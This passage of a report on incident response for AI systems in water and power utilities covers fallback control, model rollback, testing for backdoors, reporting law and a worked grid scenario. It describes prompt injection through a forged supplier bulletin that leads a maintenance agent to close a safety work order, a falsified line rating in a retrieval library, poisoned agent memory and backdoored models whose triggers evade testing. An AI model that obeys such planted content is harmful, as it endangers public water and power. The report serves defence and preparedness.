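| Output outside the limits | The controller compares each value with fixed limits | The controller rejects the value and switches to conventional dosing |
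| Frozen output | The dose stays the same while flow and water quality change | An alarm sounds and the shift supervisor decides |
| Plausible but wrong output | A separate chlorine analyser or a hand test disagrees | The shift supervisor orders conventional or manual dosing |

The timer and the limits have to be in separate equipment that an attacker can't change by compromising the AI. Software can handle the first two states without a person. The other states, which an attacker would probably try to produce, need a person with another source of information.

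Switching from the AI to the conventional controller can also change the dose abruptly. If the AI is dosing at 1.8 milligrams per litre, which is right for today's warm water, but the conventional controller still has a setting of 1.2 from the spring, a sudden changeover would cut the dose by a third. Engineers can avoid this by having the conventional controller track the AI's setting during normal operation. But if the AI's setting is wrong, the conventional controller will then start from the same wrong value. The playbook should therefore give a safe starting dose for each season, which staff can enter by hand.

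The playbook should also state how long the fallback can last. A plant may be able to dose by hand for one shift with the staff on site but need two more people to keep it up for a week. If validating a repaired model takes a month, the operator has to find those people or restore conventional automation.

### Removing the cause

In an ordinary intrusion, the team removes malware, fixes the vulnerability and restores from a backup. For AI incidents, CoSAI recommends different remedies depending on the part affected. Teams should remove poisoned data and rebuild the search index, roll a compromised model back to a secure version, or correct the prompts and controls around the model. Rebuilding the index matters because it can still contain a deleted document's text or a numerical representation of it.

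Replacing the model may not end the incident, because if the attacker's instruction is in an agent's memory, a new model will read it and may follow it too. *Compositional Threat Analysis* recommends rebuilding every changeable part from a known good source that the agent could not reach, and keeping at least one recovery copy offline or under separate administration. The team also has to undo the agent's work. After the pump 3 incident, someone should reopen the work order, inspect the pump and check every other order the agent closed after the bulletin arrived.

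Responders who roll back a predictive model have to decide how far back to go. Suppose a utility retrains a pump-failure model on the first of each month, using the previous 12 months of readings. On 20 November it discovers that an intruder has been altering readings since 3 May. The six versions from June to November were all trained on altered data, so the newest unaffected version dates from 1 May. If the utility keeps only its last six versions, it has no clean version to restore.

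If it does have the May version, that model is more than six months out of date and may have drifted. Engineers should compare it with the conventional maintenance schedule before relying on it. The altered readings also remain in the historian, and unless someone removes them, every monthly model through next November's will be trained on some of them.

The 3 May alteration is the earliest anyone has found, but there may be earlier ones. The team can check older readings against sources the intruder couldn't reach, such as paper inspection records, and choose an even older version of the model if the readings don't match. If the supplier delivered the model with a backdoor, every version may contain it. Rolling back won't help then, and the utility has to use a different model or work without one. Rolling back can also bring back a security flaw that a later update fixed.

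### When is a repaired model clean?

After an ordinary software fix, a team can repeat the attack to confirm that it fails. Microsoft points out that a language model's answers vary, so one failed attack doesn't prove the fix worked. Repeated trials account for the randomness, but hidden behaviour is harder to find.

CoSAI describes AgentPoison, a research attack that plants false examples in an agent's memory or document store. Across three agents, it achieved the attacker's final aim in at least 63% of attempts, while accuracy on ordinary requests fell by no more than 1%. A utility that compared accuracy on ordinary requests before and after such an attack would see almost no difference.

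Predictive models have the same weakness. Suppose a leak-detection model reads 40 flow meters, each with 1,000 possible values, and a backdoor suppresses the alarm whenever one particular meter reports one particular value. If engineers simulate leaks with random readings, each test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of including that value, so they need about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of finding the backdoor. If the backdoor requires particular values on two meters, they need about three million. They might run that many on a small model in a few hours, but a third meter would raise the number to three billion.

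Testing therefore can't prove that a model is clean. The decision has to combine evidence about where the model came from with evidence about how it behaves:

- **Origin:** The team trained it from a trusted starting point on data that it has checked against an independent source. Further training of a compromised model may leave the backdoor in place.
- **Known attack:** The attack fails in repeated trials. *The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* advises turning each incident into a permanent test, which the team can run again after every update.
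- **Normal work:** The model performs well on a test set that was out of the intruder's reach.
- **Trial running:** The model runs beside the process for a time without controlling it, and engineers compare its output with what the plant actually did.

A trial with no unsafe recommendations gives limited reassurance, because a model that averages three a month still has about a 5% chance of making none in a given month. Fixed limits in the controller should stay in place after the model returns to service, because they restrict the damage from a backdoor that every test missed.

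CoSAI recommends restoring service in stages, with closer monitoring and leadership approval at the main stages. The dosing model could at first only give advice, with staff approving each dose, and then control dosing automatically on day shifts only.

### Communication and review

Ordinary playbooks have messages ready for customers, managers and the press, and CoSAI wants the same for AI. Ordinary playbooks are less likely to include a warning to people who have already used the output. After the pump 3 incident, the first message should go to technicians and control-room staff: "Do not rely on any advice the maintenance assistant has given since 18 November. Ask the duty engineer about any work order it closed." Staff should send this warning through a channel that the suspect agent can't read or change.

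The playbook should include a separate message asking the provider to preserve its logs, keep the current version available for investigators and say whether other customers have reported the same fault. It should also list the legal reporting deadlines, which vary by country and sector.

CoSAI advises holding a blameless review within one to two weeks of resolving the incident. But if resolving an AI incident includes three months of validating a new model, the review would come more than three months after the failure, and other models on the site may have the same weakness. A short review once the fallback is stable would avoid this delay, and a full one could follow later.

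The review should also cover whether to restore the AI at all. Reviewers of ordinary incidents assume that a system such as an email server will return to service, but after weeks without the model, plant staff can judge how much they needed it. If conventional dosing used 2% more chlorine and caused no other trouble, the utility may decide that the model isn't worth the risk.

### The CSIRO criterion

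Incident response is the fifth of Thapa and colleagues' criteria for AI in critical infrastructure. They want responders to treat models, data, prompts, outputs, retrieval sources, tool permissions and decision authority as objects of an incident in their own right. The response must also support quarantine, evidence preservation, degraded or manual fallback, vendor coordination, legal reporting and continuity of service.

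Including decision authority is the most original part. If staff have started approving an assistant's switching advice without reading it, the assistant is in effect making the decisions, and a software scan won't detect this. Responders have to find out whether a person or the assistant was deciding, and restore a person's control before restarting the system.

By this standard, CoSAI's framework covers prompts, data, retrieval sources and evidence well, but it mentions fallback and continuity only briefly and gives no steps for a running plant. The nine-agency guidance requires a fallback but gives little detail on investigating a model, so a utility needs both documents. Thapa and colleagues call the general problem a "principle-to-procedure gap", meaning that guidance names good properties, such as human oversight, without specifying how to escalate a decision or roll back a model during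 continuous operation. Their own criterion has the same limitation, since it lists what a response must cover but not how to do it.

### How much priority do playbooks deserve?

In their July 2026 agenda, Gekker and colleagues rank incident response frameworks and playbooks third among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security. Fourteen experts from industry, government and civil society rated the importance of possible projects from 1 to 5. Seven others rated the effort each would take, and two researchers counted existing work. The team then calculated:

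cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Before averaging the importance ratings, the team converted 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. Incident response had the fourth-highest cost-effectiveness score, 1.00, but ranked third because the team placed assessment and auditing protocols, which scored 1.74, on its separate list of the most important projects.

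The ranking of incident response is sensitive to a single expert's score. Its average importance was 11.5, the second lowest of the 20 projects with published scores, so its place is due to low expected effort, few existing projects or both. An average above 10 means that at least one expert gave it the top mark. If one such expert had chosen 4 instead of 5, the average would have fallen by at least 6.4 points (90 ÷ 14) and cost-effectiveness would have been 0.44 or lower, below every project on the published list.

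The experts were also judging work for the whole field, with a focus on the most advanced AI, so the ranking is little help in deciding what a waterworks should do first. A basic playbook for one model is worth writing at a utility because it probably takes a few people an afternoon, and most of the decisions in it are much harder to make during an incident.

### A one-page template

CoSAI organises playbooks by type of attack. A utility should probably start with one page per AI system instead, because the night shift will know which model looks wrong long before anyone knows why. The rows are in the order staff would need them, and the first seven are for the control room. If nobody can fill in an entry, the operator has a decision to make or a contract to change.

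| Item | To fill in |
|---|---|
| AI system | Name ……, version ……, provider ……, location …… |
| What it affects | Process or decision ……, time before harm ……, severity level …… |
| Open this page if | Output is outside …… to ……; output disagrees with …… by more than …… for …… minutes; no output for …… seconds; the provider sends a warning; staff distrust the output |
| Who may order the fallback | Shift supervisor ……, deputy …… |
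| Fallback | Conventional or manual control ……, safe starting setting ……, staff needed ……, longest duration …… |
| Call an engineer before switching off if | Conditions ……, telephone …… |
| First calls | SOC ……, control engineer ……, data scientist ……, provider's 24-hour line and customer number …… |
| Cut off without erasing | Disconnect the output at ……, revoke account ……, block traffic to ……, stop automatic retraining at …… |
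| Copy before changing anything | Inputs and outputs, logs, memory, documents, prompts, settings, model file and hash; save to …… |
| Check and undo | Settings, work orders and decisions since ……; person in charge …… |
| Tell | Users of the output ……, systems that depend on it ……, authorities and deadlines …… |
| Trusted copies | Model version dated ……, training data checked up to ……, offline location …… |
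| Tests before return | Attack repeated …… times, protected test set ……, trial beside the process for …… days |
| Who approves the return | Control engineer …… and tester …… |
| Review | First review within …… days of a stable fallback, full review by ……, owner …… |
| Upkeep | Last practised ……, last updated ……, printed copy kept at …… |

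## How would such a playbook run at a power utility, and have such plans been tested?

Thapa and colleagues describe a grid scenario in which a supplier's AI assistant reads a falsified document and recommends an unsafe switching step. They give no times or quantities, so all those in the version below are invented.

Suppose a transmission company supplies a city through two parallel lines, each carrying 400 megawatts on a hot evening. Line 2 can safely carry 650 megawatts. Three days ago, an intruder used a supplier's stolen password to change that rating to 900 in a note on the grid's layout. The note is in the document library that the AI assistant searches. At 18:00 a sensor reports a hot joint on line 1, and a control-room worker asks the assistant what to do. It recommends taking line 1 out of service so that a crew can inspect the joint.

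The advice looks like normal procedure. With line 1 out, line 2 would have to carry all 800 megawatts, which is below 900 but 23% above the real limit. An overloaded line heats up, stretches and sags. If line 2 sagged into a tree or protection equipment disconnected it, the city would lose both lines.

### From first doubt to containment

This company's rules require a power-flow study before any switching, to calculate how much each line would carry afterwards. The study takes its ratings from a separate equipment database that the intruder couldn't reach. At 18:06 it shows that line 2 would be overloaded. This contradicts the assistant, and such a disagreement is one of the triggers on the assistant's page of the playbook.

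| Stage | What happens | Minutes | Ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The study contradicts the assistant | 6 | 18:06 |
| Alert validation | A control engineer repeats the study with fresh readings and confirms the rating of line 2 | 5 | 18:11 |
| Interpretation | A SOC analyst finds the layout note in the assistant's log, and the machine-learning engineer on call confirms that the assistant took the figure of 900 from it | 12 | 18:23 |
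| Escalation | The shift supervisor and the analyst brief the duty manager | 4 | 18:27 |
| Approval | The duty manager agrees to close the document library | 3 | 18:30 |
| Containment | The analyst revokes the assistant's account and blocks access to the library without deleting anything, while staff pause two other tools that read it | 10 | 18:40 |
| Confirmation | Staff check that all three tools are cut off, that nobody is acting on the false rating and that every line is within its limits | 15 | 18:55 |
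| Total | | 55 | |

At 18:11, without waiting for most of these steps, the shift supervisor tells everyone in the control room to stop using the assistant and go back to the written procedures. The playbook allows this without anyone else's approval. The other 44 minutes are spent on people and software outside the room. Closing the library needs the duty manager's approval because it leaves repair crews without manuals for the night.

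One of the two other tools is an outage planner, which schedules switching for maintenance work. It has read the same note, so its safety check uses the false rating and will find nothing wrong. At 20:00 it will send the night's schedule to the company's second control centre, which relies on that check. The company therefore has 120 minutes from the first unsafe advice, and in this version it finishes with 65 minutes to spare.

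The outcome depended on one person running a study. If the worker had skipped it, an overload alarm would probably have sounded soon after line 1 went out, and staff would have put the line back in service. The company might then have recorded a human error and left the false note in the library. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human labour gradually and leave people fewer chances to intervene in real time. A company that dropped the study to save six minutes would lose one of those chances.

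### What each gap costs

The next table repeats the calculation with parts of the preparation missing. The missing log is the record of which documents the assistant retrieved.

| Stage | Nothing missing | No document log | No AIBOM | No machine-learning engineer on call | All three missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Alert validation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Interpretation | 12 | 50 | 12 | 57 | 95 |
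| Escalation | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Approval | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Containment | 10 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Confirmation | 15 | 35 | 15 | 15 | 35 |
| Total minutes | 55 | 113 | 85 | 100 | 188 |
| Finished at | 18:55 | 19:53 | 19:25 | 19:40 | 21:08 |

Without the document log, the analyst and the engineer have to search the library for the source of the figure, which adds 38 minutes. Asking the assistant again may not help, because it might retrieve different documents. They also can't list the other answers that drew on the note, so someone has to reread three days of switching advice, which adds another 20 minutes.

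Together, the AIBOMs and the company's record of how it connected each product show which tools read the library. Without them, staff spend an extra 30 minutes phoning the owners and suppliers of a dozen products. If no machine-learning engineer is on call, the analyst waits 45 minutes for one to answer the phone and log in. A trained analyst with a complete log could perhaps do without the engineer here, because the false rating is in plain text, but would have more trouble with a demand forecast that comes in 6% low.

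With these numbers, the company can finish its response before the planner's schedule goes out if it has any one of the gaps, but not if it has any two. Lacking both an AIBOM and an engineer brings the total to 130 minutes, and the other two pairs of gaps bring it to 143 and 158.

The company could save time by calling suppliers while it waits for the engineer, but that would only bring the worst case down from 188 minutes to 158, which is still too late. It could also pause every product that might read the library as soon as the engineer confirmed the false rating at 18:11. It would then meet the deadline whatever was missing. But because it wouldn't know which products read the library, it would have to run the night shift without a dozen of them, most of them working properly.

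Real incidents may well go more slowly than this. OpenAI had far more machine-learning engineers than any utility, yet on 19 July its responders took 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert to make their first move to stop the runs. If every stage in the grid case took twice as long, a fully prepared company would finish in 110 minutes, and a company with any one of the gaps would miss the deadline.

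A missing log can also make a response look faster than it was. Latency is measured from the start of the unsafe behaviour. Suppose the log shows that the assistant gave a maintenance planner the same false rating at 15:00 the day before. The true latency would then be 27 hours and 55 minutes. A company without the log would miss the earlier answer and report 113 minutes.

### Recovery

The next morning, the company copies the library for investigators, restores the note from an offline copy and compares every rating in the library with the equipment database. It finds two more false ratings, on lines that nobody had asked about. Staff rebuild the search index, replace the supplier's password and review every switching recommendation made since the first change. They also ask control-room staff how often they accepted the assistant's advice before seeing a study.

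For the next two weeks the assistant runs but no one acts on its advice, while engineers compare each recommendation with a power-flow study. All 40 recommendations are sound, but a trial this short can't rule out occasional unsafe advice. The control engineer and the tester therefore approve the assistant's return on condition that the study stays compulsory. They also have the provider change the assistant so that it takes ratings from the equipment database and ignores any in notes.

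### AI exercises since 2024

The US government held its first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents in June 2024. CISA ran it through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with industry. According to CISA, more than 50 AI experts from government and business spent four hours at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia, working through a simulated incident in an AI-enabled system.

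CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* gives four objectives for this exercise and the one that followed:

- Explore what information government and companies could share about incidents in AI-enabled systems.
- Examine how companies respond to an AI incident with several stages.
- Find weaknesses in response plans, information sharing and resilience.
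- Assess what each side needs in order to work together.

This is mostly about cooperation between organisations and less about whether an analyst at a utility can trace a false rating to a document.

The second exercise is the closest public precedent for the grid case. In it, AI companies and infrastructure operators that were putting AI into their operational environments tested a draft playbook for collaborating on AI incidents. CISA has published the scenario of the first exercise and says the lessons from both were to go into the playbook. Operators have therefore rehearsed an AI incident with the government, but CISA's page on the series gives no results, such as how long participants took to agree on a response or which steps failed.

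### GridEx

GridEx, the largest security exercise for the North American electricity industry, doesn't seem to have covered an AI incident yet. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the grid's reliability, has run it every two years since 2011. More than 370 organisations took part in GridEx VIII in November 2025, up from over 250 in 2023, according to SecurityWeek (2025).

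SANS's *GridEx VIII 2025* lists six objectives, none of which mentions AI. They include validating response plans, coordinating with suppliers and other sectors, and checking backup communications. NERC published its lessons from the exercise on 2 March 2026 (American Public Power Association, 2026). ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* summarises the main recommendations, which concern drones, the electricity needs of defence sites, and communication between the bodies that coordinate the grid in an emergency. An AI failure may still have been part of the detailed scenario or of one utility's own version of it.

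The GridEx format would suit an AI incident well. Participants play from their own workplaces for two days, responding to a timed sequence of events and practising their internal procedures, which is a harder test than a tabletop discussion. The organisers could add a false line rating to the sequence and see which utilities notice. Small utilities could also join, since *GridEx VIII* (Graham, 2025) describes new options for utilities of every size. The next exercise is due in 2027.

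Operators are also getting this general advice from within their industry. In November 2026 the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a trade group, urged chief executives to test response and recovery, as Geller (2026) reported in *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery*.

### How many organisations have rehearsed a plan?

The best available figure on testing comes from ISACA's 2026 AI poll, in which 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. The poll drew more than 3,400 responses from people who work in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology (ISACA, 2026). ISACA ran the poll itself and sells training and certificates in the subject.

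The true share may be somewhat higher. KBI.Media's *AI Adoption Outpaces Governance and ROI, ISACA Research Find* (2026) reports that 39% of respondents didn't know whether their organisation had a process, and excluding them raises the share from 12% to about 20%. But a way to shut down an AI system is only one part of an incident plan, so fewer organisations will have rehearsed a complete one.

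ISACA also asked how quickly respondents could halt an AI system after a security incident. In ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026), 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, 7% expected to need longer and 56% didn't know. Not knowing matters much less for a privacy officer, who has little reason to know, than for a shift supervisor. The 32% were also reporting a belief, and "halt" can mean different things. In the grid case, the supervisor could truthfully answer 11 minutes, even though the planner went on using the false rating for longer.

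Keepit, which sells data backup, surveyed IT and security leaders and found that 52% doubted their recovery plans covered AI agents, according to Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026). Only 32% tested their recovery plans monthly, but that is a demanding standard, and about 90% had evaluated a large-scale data recovery at least once.

Almost every organisation has a plan for ordinary incidents. Sygnia, an incident response firm, surveyed 600 senior security decision-makers in 2026 and found that 99% of organisations had a formal one. Yet 73% of security leaders said they wouldn't be fully ready to carry it out if a major attack came the next day, according to TechTarget's *The incident response mistake 73% of leaders make*. That figure may overstate the problem, because few managers would call themselves fully ready and Sygnia has a commercial interest in their concern. But the article traces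 the problem mainly to missing decision authority and unrehearsed escalation, which a written AI playbook alone wouldn't fix.

None of these published findings covers infrastructure operators separately. A power company might do better than average because its control-room staff already rehearse blackouts and equipment failures, or worse because it has to keep running while it responds. New York's regulator will soon have every utility's AI inventory and procedures, and could ask each utility when it last practised switching off a model.

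### What a tabletop exercise can and can't show

A tabletop exercise is a good way to expose disagreements about who decides. If the shift supervisor and the duty manager each think the other can close the document library, they will find out in the first half hour, at no risk to the grid. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* suggests the right questions for such a session: who can halt an AI-enabled process, under what conditions and how fast.

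West and Gologorsky (2026), in *Train as you fight*, a commentary on government cyber security, report that exercises also revealed people inside and outside their organisation whom the documented workflow had left out. They recommend checking that the staff call-in list is up to date. For an AI incident, the person most likely to be missing from such documents is someone at the provider.

A tabletop exercise usually starts with the organiser announcing that something is wrong, so it doesn't test whether anyone would have noticed. It also doesn't test whether the log contains the documents the AI retrieved, because participants tend to assume that it does. An analyst can correctly answer "I would check which documents it used" in a few seconds, but the check itself may take 50 minutes.

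In the fully prepared version of the grid case, escalation and approval, the stages a tabletop exercise tests best, take 7 of the 55 minutes (13%). An exercise could save more time at a company that hasn't settled who decides, since its approval stage could take hours. Once the company has settled that, further tabletop exercises will save it very little time.

### A stronger test

Thapa and colleagues want researchers to build test environments that resemble real infrastructure, with old equipment, mixed office and plant data, supplier-controlled components, and little time to intervene. They also want tests to measure more than whether an attack succeeds. The table applies their measures to the grid case.

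| What to measure | What the company would record |
|---|---|
| Detection-to-containment latency | Minutes from the first unsafe recommendation to confirmed containment, compared with the 120 available |
| Whether staff can act on the warning | How many shifts chose a correct next step without outside help |
| Safe fallback | Whether every line stayed within its limits while staff worked without the assistant |
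| Containment of the spread | How many other tools used the false rating before staff cut them off |

Control rooms often have a training simulator, which the company could connect to a copy of the assistant and its library. Testers would plant a false rating in the copy without mentioning AI to the shift beforehand, because staff who know the assistant is under test will distrust everything it recommends. The testers should also count how often staff reject sound advice, since a shift that rejects all advice would catch every attack but get no benefit from the assistant.

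One run proves little, because a shift that would catch the fault only half the time has an even chance of passing. If the company tests 12 shifts and nine catch the false rating, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 95%. The company would still learn more from 12 runs than from another discussion, and would probably learn the most from the three failures.

Repeating the test lets testers measure progress. West and Gologorsky give the example of an analyst who completes a technical exercise on day 1 with 50% accuracy in four hours, and a comparable one on day 25 with 75% accuracy in three. For AI incidents, testers need to plant a different fault each time, such as a wrong line rating in one test and a missing procedure step in the next. Otherwise the analysts will learn to check line ratings and little else.

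Laboratories can test the AI itself more aggressively than a utility can. In August 2025, Idaho National Laboratory announced Testing for AI Grid Resilience, an initiative to find and reduce the risks of AI-enhanced grid management systems (Huffman, 2025, *TAIGR*). Such testing could show how an assistant behaves when its documents are false, but not whether a utility's own night shift would notice the problem.

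West and Gologorsky argue that teams don't need an exact replica of their network to train well, so a small electric cooperative could run useful exercises without a simulator. An engineer could print ten switching recommendations, three of them unsafe, and ask each staff member to mark the ones they would refuse and explain why. The cooperative could also call its AI provider's emergency line at 2 a.m. on a Sunday and time how long it takes to reach someone who can say which version of the model is running.

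## Who must be told about an AI incident, and who can help?

An engineer on the AI provider's emergency line can probably say which version of a model is running, but not which pump it controls. Another party, such as the OT vendor or the integrator, may know that. The OT vendor makes the controllers and other plant equipment, sometimes with AI built in. The integrator is a contractor that connects products from different companies into one working system. The table lists what each party is likely to have, inferred from the work it normally does.

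| Party | What it holds | What it can do | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Process readings, its own logs, knowledge of the plant | Start the fallback, revoke accounts, save evidence on its own computers | How the model works inside |
| AI provider | Weights, version history, logs on its servers, sometimes an agent's reasoning | Restore an older version, preserve records, check whether other customers have the same fault | What the output does in the plant |
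| OT vendor | Device software, update records, engineering tools | Fix or disable a built-in AI feature | How the model was trained, if another company built it |
| Integrator | Connection diagrams, settings, often a remote-access account | Trace which systems use the model's output | What the operator has changed since the job ended |

CoSAI divides duties between only two parties, providers and consumers. Providers, the companies that develop or host models and agents, secure the model and its servers. Consumers, which include both application developers and the organisations that use the finished product, handle prompts, filtering, compliance and detection.

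An OT vendor that builds a maintenance assistant on someone else's model is both a consumer to the model's developer and a provider to the utility. The vendor and the utility could each assume the other is watching for prompt injection, and the integrator has no clear place in the scheme. For each AI product, the operator should therefore write down which company has each duty and get all the companies to agree before the product goes live.

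### Contract terms that decide who turns up

Deadlines for warnings can add up along a supply chain. Suppose a model developer promises to tell its customers about a compromise within 72 hours, the OT vendor promises to pass warnings on within 48 hours, and the integrator within 24. The utility could then wait 144 hours, or six days. The utility can shorten the wait by requiring the vendor to warn it directly and by subscribing to the model developer's security notices.

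The provider should keep its logs long enough to cover tampering that goes unnoticed for months. In the pump-failure example, the intruder altered readings for 201 days, so a provider that deletes its logs after 30 days would have had no logs from the first 171 days.

A promise of "24-hour support" may only mean that somebody opens a ticket at night. The operator should specify in the contract how soon an engineer with access to the model's records will join a call. The next morning may be soon enough for a maintenance-planning model, but even a one-hour response could be too slow for a chlorine-dosing model, so the operator still needs a fallback.

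A standard confidentiality clause may stop the operator from disclosing technical details of the product, even to another utility with the same fault. The contract should include an exception that lets the operator share incident details with authorities, sector information-sharing centres and other affected customers.

### Reporting deadlines

European and Australian operators have general duties to report serious cyber incidents. The United States has passed a similar law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), but its main reporting duties don't apply until CISA's final rule takes effect. The table shows the rules as of early December 2026.

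| Law | Status | Who must report, and to whom | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA, United States | Pending | Covered infrastructure organisations, to CISA | 72 hours after reasonably believing that a qualifying incident occurred; 24 hours after paying a ransom |
| NIS2, EU | In force through national laws | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, to a national response team or authority | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notification in 72 hours, final report one month after that notification |
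| DORA, EU | In force since January 2025 | Banks, insurers and other financial firms, to their regulator | 4 hours after classifying an incident as major and at most 24 hours after becoming aware of it; further reports follow |
| AI Act, Article 73, EU | Postponed in practice for infrastructure AI | Providers of high-risk AI, to a market surveillance authority | At most 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
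| Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, Australia | In force | Organisations responsible for critical assets, to the Australian Signals Directorate | 12 hours for a significant impact on availability, 72 hours for other relevant impacts |

CISA proposed its CIRCIA rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline to finish it. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that the final version went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November. A major federal rule normally takes effect no sooner than 60 days after publication, so operators are unlikely to have to report incidents under this one before February 2027.

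Mascellino adds that only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA for now. This is generally true, but some sectors have their own rules. For example, the grid standard CIP-008 requires power companies to notify CISA and the electricity sector's information-sharing centre within one hour of determining that a reportable incident has occurred. *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, points out that a single incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross says officials have paid "a lot of attention" to fitting the final rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

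NIS2 suits the uncertainty of AI incidents fairly well. In the 24-hour warning, the operator has to say whether it suspects a malicious act but doesn't have to prove it. If the operator is still dealing with the incident when the final report is due, it can send a progress report then and the final report later, which helps when validating a repaired model takes three months. The national response team should also reply, within 24 hours where possible, and offer advice on containment if the operator asks. Because NIS2 is a directive, each country has to turn it into national law, and several were late in doing so, so operators have to check their own country's version.

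CIRCIA's 72-hour deadline starts when the operator reasonably believes that a covered incident has occurred. A utility that spends three weeks working out whether drift or tampering caused its low demand forecast could argue that the 72 hours began only when it finished. DORA has a similar weakness because its four-hour deadline starts when a firm classifies an incident as major, but its 24-hour limit restricts how long the firm can take to decide.

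Article 73 of the AI Act is the only duty in the table written specifically for AI. It covers malfunctions as well as attacks, and it puts the main duty on the AI provider. Operators that identify a serious incident must inform the provider first and then the authorities. AI used as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity counts as high-risk. But in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the rules for that category to 2 December 2027, so Article 73 will have little effect until then. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

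Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers, including OT vendors, to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product or that a severe incident has affected its security. They must also inform affected users, so a utility may hear about a compromised controller sooner than its contract requires.

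### Does it count if nobody broke in?

Lawmakers wrote CIRCIA and NIS2 with ordinary cyber incidents in mind. CISA's proposed rule defines a cyber incident as an occurrence that actually jeopardises, "without lawful authority", an information system or the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information on it. An operator has to report only a substantial incident, meaning one that leads to at least one of four results:

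- A substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.
- A serious impact on the safety and resilience of operational systems.
- A disruption of business or industrial operations.
- Unauthorised access through a cloud provider, another hosting company or a supply-chain compromise.

NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of services that network and information systems provide. The operator must report an incident if it has caused, or is "capable of causing", severe operational disruption or financial loss, or if it could do considerable damage to others.

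The next table applies both texts to cases from earlier sections. Its entries are interpretations of the wording rather than a regulator's rulings, and the final CIRCIA rule may differ from the proposal.

| What happened | CIRCIA, as proposed | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder changes a line rating in the utility's document library, and staff catch the bad advice in time | A cyber incident, but probably not a substantial one | Probably reportable, because it could have blacked out a city |
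| Staff follow the advice and the city loses power | Reportable | Reportable |
| A forged supplier bulletin, which staff upload themselves, makes an agent close a safety work order | Arguable, and only if serious effects follow | Arguable, and only if severe effects were possible |
| A leak-detection model arrives from its supplier with a backdoor, which engineers find before it causes harm | Probably not reportable | Arguable |
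| Drift makes a forecast wrong, and the utility runs short of power | Not reportable, because nobody acted without authority | Arguable, because the definition doesn't require an attacker |

Existing definitions are arguably sufficient because they are broad. Neither text limits incidents to particular techniques or requires an attacker to break through a firewall. A forged bulletin that makes an agent close a work order has changed information on the utility's system in a way that nobody with authority wanted. Security teams already treat it as an incident when a fraudster tricks a clerk into changing a supplier's bank details, and lawyers could apply the same reasoning to an agent.

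NIS2 also supports this view. Its early warning includes whether the operator suspects a malicious act, which would make little sense if every incident involved an attacker. Australia's definition is arguably clearer, because it includes unauthorised modification of data and unauthorised impairment of a program's reliability, which together come close to describing data poisoning.

But "integrity" usually means that nobody has improperly altered the data. A model with a backdoor can be the exact file the supplier released, and the utility's system can store and transmit its bad advice unaltered. The agent in the forged-bulletin case also had permission to close work orders. A cautious lawyer could conclude that every system worked as designed and that the utility had received bad advice, as it might from a careless consultant.

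The definitions probably cover most deliberate attacks, including those without a break-in, so the bigger gap is in the reporting thresholds. Under the proposed American rule, a utility that finds a backdoor in an AI model before it does harm may have no duty to tell anyone, even if 50 other utilities run the same model. NIS2 handles near misses better because its threshold includes harm that an incident could have caused. Neither text clearly covers an AI failure that has no attacker.

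Regulators could fix much of this with guidance instead of new laws. CISA could add a poisoned model, a manipulated recommendation and a case of drift to the examples that accompany its final rule, and say which are reportable. Until then, an operator that isn't sure whether it must report an incident can do so voluntarily under either system, and probably should if other organisations use the same product.

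### CISA's collaboration playbook

In January 2025 CISA published the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, after operators and AI companies tested a draft in the agency's second AI exercise. It is a voluntary guide to sharing information about cyber incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems with the government and other companies. Despite its name, it doesn't tell responders how to contain a model.

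CISA wants a company to describe what happened, how staff noticed, which AI systems the incident affected, any technical signs of the attack, and what has been done or still needs doing. A useful report on the forged bulletin would include the hidden instruction, the document's hash, the model's version and the tool call that closed the work order. It wouldn't need the technician's name or a diagram of the pumping station.

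The company sends this information to CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which can check it, combine it with other reports and warn agencies and companies that may be at risk. The sender can limit circulation with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that runs from red, for named recipients only, to clear, for anyone. The labels rely on trust, so a company that fears a lawsuit also needs legal protection.

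CISA doesn't appear to publish a count of AI reports, so it is hard to tell how much companies use the playbook. The arrangements around it have also changed since January 2025, and in November 2026 CISA introduced a new general reporting form. According to Mascellino, the form has questions about malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats, and uses MITRE ATT&CK terms to describe attackers' activity. An operator with a poisoned model may have to fit the incident into one of those categories and explain the rest. The playbook's list is still useful for deciding what to include in that explanation.

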